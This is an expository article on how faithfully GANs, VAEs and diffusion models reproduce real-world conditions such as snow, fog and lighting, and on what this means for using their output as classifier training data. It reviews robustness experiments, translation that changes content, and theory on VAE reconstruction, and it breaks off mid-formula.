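# How faithfully deep generative models reproduce natural conditions, and what this means for training on their output

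## What does it mean for a generative model to reproduce natural conditions?

A deep generative model is a neural network that trains on a collection of examples, such as photographs, sounds or measurements, and then produces new examples of the same kind. It can serve as a learned simulator, supplying training data for another model in place of data from the world or from a hand-built simulator. For example, a team whose road-sign classifier has to work in snow, but which has few photographs of snowy roads, can use a generative model to make more. Whether the team should do this depends on how well the generated images match the full variety of snow on real roads.

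Every street scene that a car's camera might record has some probability of being recorded, and these probabilities make up the real distribution, P. Nobody can write P down, so a developer works from a training sample, a finite number n of photographs from P. A model trained on that sample produces its various outputs with probabilities that make up the generated distribution, G. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the field as building a model whose new examples seem to come from the same, generally unknown, distribution as the training examples.

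A finite sample gives very little information about an arbitrary P. Yang and E (2021) point out in *Generalization and Memorization* that the number of samples needed to estimate a general distribution to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A photograph has at least one dimension per pixel. The image generator BigGAN trained on at most ten million images of 512 by 512 pixels, whereas the general theory would require more than 10^(512 × 512) images. Its pictures were good anyway, so the distribution of photographs must be far from arbitrary, and something in the networks or their training must exploit that.

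### Three families of generator

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) presents generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) as the two main families of models with latent variables, and diffusion models as the main technology behind current systems. A latent variable is the random or encoded vector from which the generator makes a sample. The families differ in how they learn to turn that vector into an image.

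GANs came from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained two networks against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an image. The discriminator takes an image x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a training image and not a generated one. Training alternates between a step that adjusts the discriminator to raise the quantity

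average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

and a step that adjusts the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Sampling afterwards is cheap: draw a random vector and run the generator once. They also proved that if both networks could represent any function at all, the game would have a single optimum, where G equals P and the discriminator answers ½ for every image. Real networks are more limited, and the same paper warned of a failure it named "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains too long against a discriminator that has not kept up, it sends many different random vectors to the same image and loses variety. The usual name for such loss of variety is mode collapse.

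In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) used an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps each image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over latent codes, given by a mean and a spread, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training maximises the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, which rewards good reconstruction, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard Gaussian. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and penalising it keeps the codes near the region from which new ones will be drawn. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model. Only the decoder is needed to make a new image, by decoding a code drawn from the standard Gaussian.

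A diffusion model starts from destruction. Add a little Gaussian noise to an image a thousand times over and practically nothing of the image remains. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one formula gives the noisy image at any step t directly:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is Gaussian noise, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. Training consists of repeatedly picking a training image and a random step t, mixing in noise to get xₜ, having the network predict ε from xₜ, and adjusting the network to reduce the squared error. Sampling runs the process backwards from pure noise. Each step removes part of the noise that the network predicts and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Sampling therefore takes a thousand runs of the network, while a GAN needs one. Lai and colleagues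 devote much of their monograph to ways of reducing this number.

In these basic forms, all three families generate an image from random numbers alone. Simulating weather often requires changing an existing image instead, such as adding snow to a photo of a particular street. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call a generator that does this a model of natural variation and write it G(x, δ), where x is the input image and δ is a short list of numbers that sets the condition. If x shows a sunny street, one value of δ should produce a dusting of snow and another a blizzard.

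Robey and colleagues use a slightly different form of faithfulness. They begin with two collections of photographs, A (sunny streets, say) and B (snowy ones), and the same street need not appear in both. When x comes from A and δ is random, they require the generator's outputs to follow the distribution of B, which plays the part of P. This condition is not quite enough, because a generator could meet it by ignoring x and returning a random snowy street. That generator would be useless, since a photograph labelled "stop sign" must still show a stop sign after the generator adds snow.

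### Novelty, fidelity and coverage

Generative augmentation means adding generated samples to the training set of another model, here usually an image classifier. Robey and colleagues take a photograph x with label y, create further pairs (G(x, δ), y) for several values of δ, and train the classifier on the old and new pairs together. This is useful because labelled photographs of snow are scarce, and those of blizzards scarcer, while choosing a new δ takes almost no effort.

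The extra images need three properties to help: novelty, fidelity and coverage. Novelty is the degree to which they are not copies of training examples. Fidelity is how closely each image resembles what the real distribution contains. Coverage is how much of the real variety the generator produces, and in the right proportions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) treats these as independent qualities and calls them generalisation, fidelity and diversity. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) instead counts accuracy of the whole distribution as part of fidelity. For training data, it is useful to keep coverage separate because unrealistic images of snow and a lack of snow images need different remedies.

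A generative model can reach perfect fidelity and diversity by resampling its training data, as Alaa and colleagues observe. If a generator returns training photographs at random, every output is a real photograph, and the outputs vary just as the training set does. But training a classifier on these outputs adds nothing beyond training it on the original photographs again.

A generator of street scenes might produce images that are all new and convincing but show only clear days. Someone looking through a few dozen of them might find nothing wrong, even though rain, fog and snow are absent. Training a classifier on a million such images would not make it any better prepared for snow. Generated tables of data can have the same problem. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), a model with mode collapse may produce high-fidelity rows and still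 miss much of the variability of the real ones.

A faithful model must also produce its outputs in the right proportions. Alaa and colleagues illustrate this with cats. In their example, the real distribution has many orange tabbies, many calicos and a few exotic caracals. One model makes too many tabbies. Another can make every kind of cat in the real distribution and nothing else, but most of its output is caracals. A check of only the range of possible outputs would give the caracal model a perfect score, although it is the less faithful of the two.

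Marion and Wu give pure noise as an example of novelty without fidelity, because a random array of pixels neither copies nor resembles anything. Noise also has practically no coverage, since random pixels are extremely unlikely to form a snowy street. However, a generator can have coverage without fidelity. If it returns noise half of the time and new street scenes in their true proportions the other half, each kind of weather appears as often as it should relative to the others, but half of the images look nothing like a street.

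### Total variation distance

A single number can express how far G is from P. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, G) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − G(A)|

An event is any set of images, such as all those that contain snow or have a red car on the left. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the images fall into a finite number of categories, the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' probabilities.

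Suppose that 2% of real street scenes have snow but only 0.5% of generated scenes do. Suppose also that the generator is otherwise perfect, so that its snowy scenes vary as real snowy scenes do, and its snowless scenes as real snowless ones do. P and G then disagree most about the probability of snow, so the distance is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015. The half-sum gives the same answer, because the probabilities of snow and of no snow (0.98 against 0.995) each differ by 0.015, and half of the total is 0.015. This distance is very small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the generator still leaves out three quarters of the snowy scenes, producing about 50 in every 10,000 where real data has about 200.

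If the labels are right, the error rate of any fixed classifier on real scenes differs from its error rate on generated scenes by at most the distance TV(P, G), which here is 1.5 percentage points. This bound applies to the average over all scenes, so a classifier can have low error rates on both sets and still always be wrong in one condition. For example, a classifier that misreads every snowy scene and nothing else has an error rate of 0.5% on the generated scenes and 2% on the real ones.

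So a small distance ensures that a generator reproduces a condition only if the distance is small compared with how often the condition occurs. Suppose one snowy scene in ten is a blizzard, which makes blizzards 0.2% of all scenes. A generator that produces the right proportion of snowy scenes but replaces every blizzard with lighter snow has a distance from P of only 0.002, even though it produces no blizzards.

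An engineer may well want a higher proportion of snowy scenes than occurs naturally. The useful comparison is then between real and generated snowy scenes only. The distance between them is 0 for the generator that makes too little snow, so asking it for more snow fixes the problem. The distance is 0.1 for the generator that makes no blizzards, and generating more snowy scenes with it doesn't help because they still include no blizzards.

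Total variation distance also scores the copying generator about the same as pure noise, although noise would make far worse training data. Let A be the event that an image is one of the n training photographs. The copying generator gives A probability 1, while P gives it practically 0 because P spreads over an enormous number of possible photographs. The distance is therefore about 1, as it is for noise. It ignores how closely the generated images resemble other photographs that are likely under P. Computing the distance exactly would also require knowing P, so practitioners use substitutes such as the Fréchet Inception Distance.

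### Generalisation in a classifier and in a generator

For a classifier, generalisation has a settled meaning, which is a low error rate on images that come from P but were not in the training set. Developers can check this with labelled photographs that they held back from training. A classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still generalise. Marion and Wu recall that modern networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels, yet the same kind of network does well on new images when it is trained on true labels. This is possible because a classifier assigns a label to every possible image, and fitting the training set fixes only n of those labels, so the others can still be sensible.

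A generator that fits its training sample perfectly can only reproduce that sample, because the distribution with a perfect fit puts probability 1/n on each of the n training images. Yang and E call convergence to this distribution the memorisation phenomenon and set it in "sharp contrast" to supervised learning, which is how classifiers are trained. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at a GAN's ideal optimum, G equals whatever distribution the discriminator compares it with, and in practice that is the collection of training photographs, not P. Diffusion models have the same problem, since Marion and Wu explain that a model that exactly minimises the training loss returns near-exact copies of the training images.

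Good generators must therefore stop short of the best possible fit to their training sample. Yang and E proved that stopping short can work for the bias potential model, a simple case in which a learned function reweights a fixed starting distribution. If P has a form the model can express, training on a finite sample first brings G close to the unseen P. If training continues indefinitely, G either converges to the sample or diverges. Diffusion models that produce new images also stop short of the exact minimum of their training loss, but the reasons need a separate explanation.

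Held-out photographs are less useful for testing generative models than for testing classifiers. Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and measured the distance from the generated images, as a collection, to the training photographs and to held-out ones. The two distances stayed almost equal even as the model went from making new pictures to making copies. Both sets of photographs come from the same P and resemble each other as collections, so a generator close to one is close to the other. The training loss on held-out images did reveal the copying, but it is a poor measure of visual quality. Marion and Wu think the field still has to formalise what it means for a generative model to generalise.

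Robey and colleagues had finite collections A and B, and their method needed a generator that matched the distributions behind them. In section 7.1 of their 2020 paper, they report that better-trained generators led to more robust classifiers. But they caution that a learned model of natural variation is only as realistic as the images its deep generative network can make, so there is "no *guarantee*" that it will match real weather or lighting in every case. Citing a 2017 analysis of GANs by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, they describe ensuring that deep generative models generalise as an open problem. They propose future work on the conditions under which one can learn a reliable model of natural variation.

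## How are weather, lighting and other conditions learned from data and used in training?

Some changes to an image have an exact formula. A rotation matrix turns a picture by an angle δ, and a few lines of code can replace the black background of a handwritten digit with any colour. These models of natural variation need no training. Snow on a street has no such formula, since it settles on some surfaces and not others, hides distant objects and changes the light. For conditions like this, Robey and colleagues first learn a model of the variation, G(x, δ), from images and then use it to train a classifier.

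### Learning a condition from two sets of images

The ideal data would be pairs of photographs of the same street from the same spot, with and without snow. Such pairs are hard to get, so Robey and colleagues use the unpaired, unlabeled sets A (sunny road signs, for example) and B (snowy ones). Some researchers have, however, learned simulators from paired images.

Their simulator is an existing image-translation network called MUNIT, short for Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation. It treats every image as a combination of two codes. The content code holds what the image shows, such as a stop sign, and the style code holds the condition, such as the weather. Content codes have the same meaning for both sets, while each set has its own styles. Each set also has its own encoder, which turns an image into the two codes, and its own decoder, which turns two codes back into an image.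 Adding snow to a sunny image x takes three steps:

1. The encoder for A turns x into a content code and a sunny style code.
2. The program discards the sunny style code and draws a random snowy one, which is δ.
3. The decoder for B turns the content code and δ into a new image, G(x, δ).

Four losses train the network. The first penalizes differences between an image and the result of encoding and decoding it. The second and third penalize failure to recover the content code and the style code, respectively, when a translated image is encoded. The fourth uses a discriminator for each set, as in a GAN, which is trained to distinguish translated images from real members of the set. The first loss has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1.

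The setting δ has two numbers for small pictures of digits and eight for road signs and ordinary photographs. MUNIT's training draws these numbers from a standard Gaussian, but Robey and colleagues kept each one between −1 and 1 when they trained classifiers. Eight Gaussian numbers all fall in that range less than 5% of the time (0.683⁸ ≈ 0.047). So even if G reproduced set B perfectly with Gaussian settings, the classifier would train on a narrower selection, probably with fewer extremes.

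### Three ways to choose the settings

The classifier's training has the following objective, where w stands for the classifier's weights:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

The loss is high when the classifier mislabels the image G(x, δ), whose correct label is y. The inner maximum is the loss in the condition that the classifier handles worst for x, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If G(x, δ) is x + δ, where δ is a tiny change to each pixel, this becomes ordinary adversarial training, a standard defence against images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly.

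Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so Robey and colleagues offer three algorithms, all of which also train on the original images:

- Model-based Robust Training (MRT) tries k random settings and trains on the worst.
- Model-based Adversarial Training (MAT) starts at δ = 0 and takes k steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This works only if G is differentiable.
- Model-based Data Augmentation (MDA) draws k random settings and trains on all of them.

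The usual values of k were 10 for MRT and MAT and 3 for MDA.

Gradient search is the most effective method in ordinary adversarial training, but here random settings mostly did as well or better. One test trained classifiers on low-contrast photographs of house numbers and tested them on high-contrast ones. MRT and MDA, which draw settings at random, got 74.3% and 74.1% right. MAT, which uses gradient search, got 55.2%, slightly less than the 55.9% of a classifier trained without augmentation. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, suggests that MAT searches only near its starting point, while random draws reach the whole range of settings. This can't fully explain the results, because MAT was the best of the three on bright road signs (64.8%, against 50.4% for MRT) and on haze and rain.

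MRT and MDA often score within a point or two of each other, perhaps because MRT, as described in the published pseudocode, is close to plain random augmentation. It draws a setting for each image in a batch, repeats this several times, and keeps the draw with the highest total loss. In a batch of 64 images, the hard and easy settings largely cancel out. If the losses vary independently, keeping the worst of ten draws raises the average loss by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 if the worst setting were chosen separately for each image.

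### From mild conditions to severe ones

A team may have pictures of light snow but none of a blizzard. To imitate this situation, Robey and colleagues used CURE-TSR, a collection of road-sign images in which each condition comes in levels from 0 (absent) to 5 (extreme). They trained a simulator on unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, then used the simulator to train an MRT classifier on labelled images from level 0. They tested the classifier on levels 3 to 5. The other classifiers in the comparison had an advantage because they were trained on labelled images from both level 0 and level 2. The table gives the percentage of level 5 images that each classifier labelled correctly.

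| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

At level 3, MRT's lead was much smaller for some conditions. It scored 88.0% on snow against 86.5% for ordinary training, and 83.9% on haze against 83.8% for adversarial training. So the simulator helped most in conditions much harsher than any it had trained on. The accuracy scores fit at least two explanations. The simulator may have produced heavier snow than it had seen, or the variety of mild snow may have taught the classifier to rely more on the sign's overall shape and less on fine detail. Only the first would mean that the simulator had reproduced severe weather.

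### Unseen classes and combined conditions

Another experiment asked whether a simulator works on objects it has never seen. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and in ImageNet-C a program has added snow, fog and other corruptions to its test photographs. Robey and colleagues trained each simulator on ten classes and then used it to train classifiers on fifty different ones. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of simple image operations. These are the percentages of correct answers on corrupted images from the fifty classes:

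| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

MDA beat ordinary training on every corruption, by 9 to 26 percentage points, so the simulators did carry over to new classes.

The AugMix results seem doubtful. AugMix scored below 2% on snow, contrast and brightness, which is worse than guessing at random among the fifty classes. Robey and colleagues took this as a weakness of AugMix. But its training does not depend on which corruption is tested later, so a single classifier should serve for all five tests. It would be very odd for a classifier that classifies 29% of foggy images correctly to fail on over 99% of brightened ones. *AugMix* (2019), which introduced the method, also found that it reduced error on all three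 corruptions with the full set of 1,000 classes, from 86 to 75 for snow, from 79 to 58 for contrast and from 65 to 58 for brightness, on a scale where an older network's error counts as 100.

A fault in the evaluation, such as mismatched class numbers, therefore seems more likely than a real failure, and I would disregard those three scores. On the two remaining corruptions, AugMix did better on fog and MDA did better on frost. This comparison is also uneven, because MDA's simulator had trained on the corruption being tested, whereas AugMix deliberately excludes ImageNet-C's corruptions from its training.

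Simulators can also be chained. To get images that are both bright and snowy, Robey and colleagues passed the output of one simulator to another:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

The classifiers were trained on images without the combination and tested on images with both conditions. On house numbers with both high brightness and high contrast, MDA raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.2%. The gains on ImageNet varied widely: accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9% for brightness with low contrast, from 8.4% to 23.2% for low contrast with fog, from 50.3% to 58.8% for brightness with fog, and from 53.3% to 58.3% for brightness with snow. The test of brightness with low contrast used the second mildest of five strengths, and the other ImageNet tests used the mildest. The formula also gives both simulators the same δ, so the two conditions always vary together and most combinations of settings never occur.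 Drawing a separate δ for each would cover more combinations.

Finally, a simulator trained on one dataset can be used on another. Without augmentation, a classifier for CURE-TSR's road signs got 52.0% right in snow. MDA raised this to 62.2% with a snow simulator trained on ImageNet, and to 74.5% with one trained on CURE-TSR's own snow. The ImageNet simulator thus gave less than half of the improvement. Part of the gap may come from the change of subject, since most ImageNet photographs do not show road signs. But the two datasets also get their snow from different software, and a simulator trained on one program's snow may not match another program's snow, or real snow.

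### Which conditions did a camera record?

Only the brightness and contrast tests on the house numbers (SVHN) and a set of German road signs (GTSRB) used differences that were present in the photographs. Robey and colleagues measured brightness as a photograph's average pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and contrast as the gap between its largest and smallest values, then sorted the photographs by these measurements. A house number counted as dark if its average was below 60 and as bright if it was above 180.

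Software made all the other conditions. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used Adobe After Effects, a visual effects program, to add weather to video of Belgian streets and scenes from a game engine. Their haze combines a partly transparent gradient with smoothing and changes to exposure, brightness and contrast. They moved the gradient by hand in every frame to give an impression of depth. ImageNet-C's snow, fog and frost are also computer-made, so no classifier in the 2020 experiments was given weather recorded by a camera.

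In CURE-TSR, level 5 snow is a stronger setting of the same effect that produced level 2 snow, so a simulator that has learned the effect at a low setting may well prepare a classifier for a higher one. Real blizzards differ from light snowfall in more than intensity, because snow also covers signs, sticks to lenses and changes how people drive. Robey and colleagues call artificial variation an effective proxy when natural data is lacking, but they did not test it against real weather.

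In tests on photographed conditions, accuracy on bright house numbers rose from 30.5% with ordinary training to 70.9% with MRT, and accuracy on high-contrast German road signs rose from 44.5% to 69.4% with MDA. This is solid evidence that a learned simulator can help with real differences in lighting. However, a learned simulator is least necessary for brightness and contrast, since simple arithmetic on the pixels can change both. The comparison did not include a classifier trained on images brightened this way, which would have been a useful baseline.

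Small differences between the three algorithms deserve little weight, because one table in the paper gives 70.9% for MRT with k = 10 on bright house numbers and another gives 82.6%.

Temel and colleagues had already tried a hand-built version of the same idea, with less success. They added 3,080 training images with artificial conditions, made from only 20 originals per type of sign, and average accuracy fell by 0.45%. Adding game-engine scenes under the same kinds of conditions raised accuracy in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and condition. They attributed the drop to reusing originals that were already in the training set, and the gains to the new angles, contrasts and lighting in the game-engine scenes. Robey and colleagues changed every training image in many ways, which may be why reusing the same scenes worked for them.

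### The snapshot experiment

Robey and colleagues tested whether improving a simulator improves the classifiers trained with it, using the shift from low-contrast to high-contrast house numbers. They saved eight copies of one simulator between 10 and 4,000 training steps, and trained five MRT classifiers with each copy. The copy from step 10 produced noise, and its classifiers were about as accurate as one trained without augmentation. Accuracy rose with later copies, and the copy from step 4,000 kept the digits legible while changing the contrast. They concluded that "better models induce improved robustness".

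The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. It covers one shift, and all eight simulators come from a single training run. Repeating the classifier's training five times shows how much the classifiers vary, but not whether another simulator would behave the same way. The experiment also uses the number of training steps as a proxy for quality, but many things change during training. The digits become readable, the contrast gets closer to that of the real images, artefacts disappear, and different values of δ may begin to give different results.

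Any of these changes could have produced the rise in accuracy. Legibility alone might be enough, because a classifier can't learn what a seven looks like from an image of noise labeled "7". So the experiment shows that a half-trained simulator is a poor source of data, but it doesn't show that, among simulators with legible output, the one closest to the real distribution gives the most robust classifier. Testing that would require several fully trained simulators that preserve the digits equally well but differ in how accurately they reproduce the range of contrasts.

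### How unpaired translation can change content

Unpaired images do not show which snowy image belongs to which sunny one, so a translator can match the snowy set and still change the content of an image. Suppose each set is half stop signs and half yield signs. A network could turn every sunny stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and vice versa. Its outputs would match the snowy set, but every label carried over from the sunny images would be wrong.

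Many translation networks, including the widely used CycleGAN, have an extra loss called cycle consistency, which penalises differences between an original image and the result of translating it from A to B and back. The swapping network can also keep this loss low if the return network swaps the signs back. MUNIT's content code doesn't prevent the swap either. The decoder for B could draw a yield sign whenever the code means "stop", if the encoder for B maps yield signs to that code. All four losses would then be as low as for the correct network. In practice, leaving a shape in place is probably easier to learn than redrawing it, which favours the correct mapping.

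A round trip can also succeed because the translated image carries hidden information. According to the review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), CycleGAN has learned to hide features of the source image in its translation. The return network can then restore an object that is no longer visible.

The problem is worse when the two sets differ in content. If stop signs make up 50% of A but 20% of B, the output of a translator that preserves every sign will have a total variation distance of at least 0.3 from B. To match B exactly, the translator has to turn three in five stop signs into something else. The stated training goal of matching B's distribution then conflicts with keeping the labels correct.

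In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari demonstrated this with brain scans. They trained CycleGAN to translate one type of MRI image (Flair) into another (T1), using synthetic scans in which they could see the tumours. They kept the share of source images with a tumour at half and varied the share in the target set from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They then translated 300 new scans and used a separate classifier to look for tumours in the results.

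The classifier found more tumours in the translated scans when the target set contained more of them. CycleGAN removed tumours when the target set had only healthy scans, and added them to healthy brains when it had only scans with tumours. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the example images show the same trend. The most stable model was a simpler network with no discriminator, trained on paired scans to reproduce each pixel. It failed mainly when its training data had no tumours. Cohen and colleagues warned against using translated scans for diagnosis but did not want to discourage their use as training data. I think the warning applies to training data too, since a scan that has lost its tumour but kept the label "tumour" would mislead a classifier trained on it.

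The 2020 weather experiments largely avoided this problem because the same signs appear at every level in CURE-TSR, so the clear and snowy sets have the same content. In real collections, the content of different sets rarely matches so well. Even sorting photographs by average pixel value may separate white signs from dark blue ones, and photographs taken at night contain many more visible lights than those taken by day.

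*Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) found that current systems for translating daytime car-camera images into night-time ones add taillights and traffic lights where the daytime photograph had none. Glowing lights are typical of night photographs, so a discriminator that judges overall style encourages the translator to add them. The labels still come from the daytime photograph and omit the added lights, so a detector trained on these images would learn to treat such lights as background.

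Li and colleagues trained object detectors on real daytime images plus night images translated from daytime ones, then tested them on 3,929 real night photographs. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detector trained only on the daytime images scored 13.75. Of ten existing translation methods, five lowered the score, including CycleGAN at 13.16 and the diffusion method DDIB at 10.67. The best of the ten reached 15.08. For traffic lights alone, all ten lowered the score, from 8.28 to between 3.45 and 6.49.

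How well translation preserves a scene seems to depend on the condition. *MariData* (2026) reports that fog translations of images taken at sea kept the structure of the scene intact. Translating from day to night and back often produced severe anomalies, and translating night images into day added objects that were not there. These results were judged by eye, and a successful round trip is weak evidence of a faithful translation because translated images can carry hidden information. Still, the pattern makes sense, since fog mostly removes detail, while a change between day and night requires the network to invent some.

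To remedy this, Li and colleagues added a second part to their discriminator that labels each pixel by type of object, and the translator is penalised when background pixels begin to look like a car or a traffic light. Another loss pushes such pixels away from the average appearance of real night-time objects. With both additions the detector scored 17.40, against 14.11 without them, and its score for traffic lights rose to 8.55, just above the daytime-only detector's. But the method needs night photographs in which people have already marked the objects. A detector trained directly on the dataset's 27,971 labelled night photographs scored 17.86, slightly more than the one trained on translations.

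## What does good reconstruction guarantee?

Comparing a translator's output with a real photograph of the same sign in snow would show whether it had turned a stop sign into a yield sign. A developer can check generative models in general in a similar way, by taking a real image, having the model produce its closest version, and measuring the distance between the two. This distance, called the reconstruction error, is easy to compute on held-out photographs, unlike the total variation distance.

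A low reconstruction error shows that a model can produce something close to particular real images, but not how often it produces such images without an input image to copy, or what else it produces. The variational autoencoder illustrates this difference because its training objective has one term for reconstruction and another for sampling.

### The two terms of the VAE objective

With q(z|x) for a VAE's encoder and p(x|z) for its decoder, where x is an image and z a latent code, training maximises

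average over training images x of [ average over z from q(z|x) of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ]

Here p(z) is the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. If the decoder models each image as its output G(z) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, then log p(x|z) is −½‖x − G(z)‖² plus a constant. Maximising the first term therefore means minimising the squared reconstruction error.

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler penalty, does two jobs. Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, write q(z) for the average of the encoder's distributions over all training images, which is the distribution of codes that the decoder meets in training. The average penalty then splits exactly:

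average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z)

The first part is small when the overall distribution of the training codes is close to the prior, as sampling requires. The second part, the mutual information, measures how much information a code contains about the image it came from. Penalising it hurts reconstruction, since a decoder can't restore details that the code doesn't contain.

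If the mutual information falls to zero, which researchers call posterior collapse, the codes are useless for reconstruction. Yet *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) points out that a collapsed model can still generate samples from the real distribution when the decoder's own randomness is rich enough to produce the full variety of images without the code.

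### Why good reconstruction can go with bad samples

The opposite failure is more common. The decoder receives only codes from the encoder during training, but it receives codes from the prior during generation. A hole is a region where codes from the prior often fall but codes from the encoder almost never do, and nothing in training determines what the decoder outputs there.

*D2C* (Sinha, Meng and colleagues, 2021) defines a hole as a set of codes that has probability at least h under the prior, but at most some much smaller value under q(z). If that smaller value is around 1/n, where n is the number of training images, the decoder was probably never trained on a code from the hole. At least a share h of generated images will still come from it.

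They also proved that training codes can leave a large hole in the prior even when their divergence from it is small. If a one-dimensional Gaussian prior is divided into narrow strips of equal probability and the training codes fall only in every second strip, the codes miss about half of the prior, but their divergence from it is at most log 2, or about 0.69. These holes matter less than their size suggests, because every point in them is very close to a strip with training codes, and a smooth decoder would probably produce much the same image in both. Still, the result shows that a developer can't determine from the divergence alone how many random draws will land in untrained regions.

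Bauer and Mnih measured the effect of such a mismatch without changing reconstruction. They trained VAEs on two collections of handwritten characters, MNIST and Omniglot, then froze the encoder and decoder and trained a small network to accept or reject random codes, so that the accepted ones followed q(z) more closely. The reconstruction error stayed at 63.2 on MNIST and 73.6 on Omniglot, while the divergence term fell from 25.8 to 24.1 on MNIST and from 37.2 to 35.2 on Omniglot. Two generators can therefore reconstruct equally well but generate different distributions.

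The filter accepted only about 2% of random codes, but this exaggerates the size of the holes, because the filter also rejected codes that were merely more common under the prior than in training. The divergence gives a rough estimate of the holes' size. If the training codes filled one part of the prior evenly and left the rest empty, a drop of 1.7 would mean that the filled part held at most 18% of the prior's probability (e^−1.7 ≈ 0.18).

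Longer training may not fix this mismatch, because it can occur even at a global optimum of the VAE objective, as *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima* also shows. Diffusion models and GANs avoid it by design. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a diffusion model's noising process ends in the same Gaussian that sampling starts from. A GAN's generator receives the same kind of random vectors in training as in sampling. Sinha and colleagues suggest that avoiding the mismatch is why GANs and diffusion models produce better samples than VAEs. However, matching latent distributions does not guarantee faithfulness, since a GAN can still suffer mode collapse.

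Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, put a limit on the distance between reconstruction and generation. They define the generation error as the average loss between a random real image and an unrelated random output, and prove that, on average over training sets of n images,

|generation error − reconstruction error| ≤ (√2 · R / n) · Σᵢ √(KLᵢ + Iᵢ)

R reflects how widely the loss varies, and KLᵢ is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution for training image i and the prior. Iᵢ is the information that the decoder's output gives about that image beyond what the image's code gives, so it is high if the decoder has memorised the image. The bound separates the encoder's contribution from the decoder's, which earlier work on VAEs had not done.

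When the loss is ordinary distance, however, a small gap between reconstruction error and generation error does not show that a model is faithful. Two unrelated street scenes differ greatly even when both are real, so even a perfect generator has a large generation error. If it also reconstructs well, the gap must be large. Chen and colleagues also apply the result with a likelihood-based loss, which is more informative for comparing whole distributions.

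### Learning a condition from pairs

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) addresses the same problem as concurrent work by Robey and colleagues, but uses paired images. Each pair (x, x̃) shows one scene under two conditions, so a model that changed the sign would have a higher reconstruction error.

Their model is a conditional VAE. Its encoder sees both images and returns a Gaussian distribution over settings. A separate prior network sees only x and returns the Gaussian from which the model draws settings later. The decoder combines x with a setting to produce the new image. Writing δ for the setting after rescaling, so that the prior becomes a standard Gaussian, the learned perturbation set of x is

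S(x) = { G(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

In words, it contains everything that the decoder can make from x with settings no longer than the radius ε. Wong and Kolter ask for two properties:

- **Necessary subset:** for a real pair (x, x̃), some setting within the radius makes G(x, δ) differ from x̃ by less than a chosen error.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** when δ comes at random from the prior, cut off at the radius, the model gives x̃ at least a chosen probability density on average.

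The necessary subset property matters for adversarial training, which searches for the worst image in the set and would miss any real condition missing from the set. Sufficient likelihood matters for random augmentation. Neither property limits what else the set contains. A decoder that could turn x into any image would satisfy the necessary subset property with zero error.

### Theorem 1 and its price

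Wong and Kolter proved that training a conditional VAE well enough gives both properties. For the first, let E be the expected squared reconstruction error of a pair, which is the average of ‖G(x, δ) − x̃‖² when the encoder supplies δ. Let Kᵢ be a bound on twice the divergence between encoder and prior in latent dimension i. (The appendix omits the factor of two, but the proof needs it.) Choose an α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian in k dimensions. Then some setting δ satisfies both

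‖δ‖ ≤ B · r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

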